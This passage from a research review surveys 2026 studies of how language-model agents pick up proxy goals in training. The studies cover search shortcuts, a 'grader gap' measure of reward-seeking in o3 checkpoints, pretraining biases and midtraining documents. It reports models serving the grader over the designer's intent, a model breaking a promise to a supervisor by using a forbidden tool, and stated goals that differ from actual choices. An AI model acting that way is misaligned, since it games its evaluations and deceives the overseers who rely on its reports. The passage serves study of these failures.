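*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) used a correct reward to train agents to answer questions by searching articles about invented people. A question such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" usually takes several searches. But some training questions mentioned rare attributes, so pasting the whole question into the search engine found the right article at once. The agents learned to do this, which made them worse at real questions that they needed to break into steps. The shortcut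 affected how they searched over a whole episode, but they were still looking for the answer.

The experiment that comes closest to a persistent proxy goal is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Its proxy is "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is whatever scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the designer wants, this goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy learned the reverse. If f is the first style, the measure is

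grader gap = share of f when graders prefer it − share of f when leadership prefers it.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. The comparison also cancels any general preference for one style. The researchers applied this comparison to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between parties other than the grader stayed small.

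The same beliefs affected the model's honesty. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what graders reward had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in a copy from late in training than in an early one. The model served the grader through both code style and promise-keeping, which is better evidence of a goal than a repeated response. But Højmark and colleagues did not design the original training tasks so that the two goals would score equally, so their result shows that sensitivity to the grader grew during training but not which feature of the training data produced it.

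### What pretraining has already made familiar

Nobody can list every goal a large language model has trained on, as Brown and Young could for their maze agents, and even a simple object may already influence the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model with 20 billion parameters to walk to a goal square in a small grid. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with the key in 67% of runs.

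The experiment involved no training, so the model must already have had this tendency. Langosco and colleagues could attribute their agent's collection of spare keys to its training levels. An experimenter who repeated their study with a language model could do the same only if they had also measured how often the model collected useless keys before training.

The swapped tags in the tool study point to the same problem. A web-index marker and a Python marker would both be meaningless to a network with random weights. A pretrained model has seen them in different kinds of text, which may be why only the search-like tags produced a strong link to searching. The designer controlled how often each tag appeared with each kind of question, but not what the model had already learned about the tags.

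In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created part of this earlier influence themselves so that they could observe its effect. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Before learning the task, one copy of a 110-billion-parameter model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another copy read about dispatchers who minimize cost. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. In the test cases, the charter required a crew that was not the cheapest. The first copy chose the charter's crew in 90% of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 92%.

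The models thus made opposite choices after training on the same ambiguous examples because they had read different documents earlier. A few clear examples changed this. When 2% of the examples contradicted the documents, the first copy followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 46%. However, the first copy endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its goal is a poor substitute for testing its choices.

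The documents had less influence when another model learned the task through reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The documents made that model choose the charter's crew only 8% more often without written reasoning, compared with 34% after demonstrations. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with one random seed. Each test was a single decision, so the results don't show whether either motive would last through a long task.

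An invented world gives the designer back some control. Kabra and colleagues compared questions about real people and places with matching questions that used invented names and facts. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.6 on the real questions and 15.6 on the invented ones, presumably because it had memorized some of the real facts. After training in fictional worlds, it scored 39.1 on the real questions and 40.6 on the invented ones. The gap remained in agents trained on real articles. Fiction can remove the influence of memorized facts, but a model given an unfamiliar shipping charter can still draw on general knowledge about profit.

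The experimenter therefore needs to test the model on the same conflicts before and after training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* included a test before training and found that the gap between its two scores came from reinforcement learning, not from the original model. A second run with the cues swapped, as in the tool study, would show whether the model followed a proxy because of the training correlation or because it was already biased towards that proxy.
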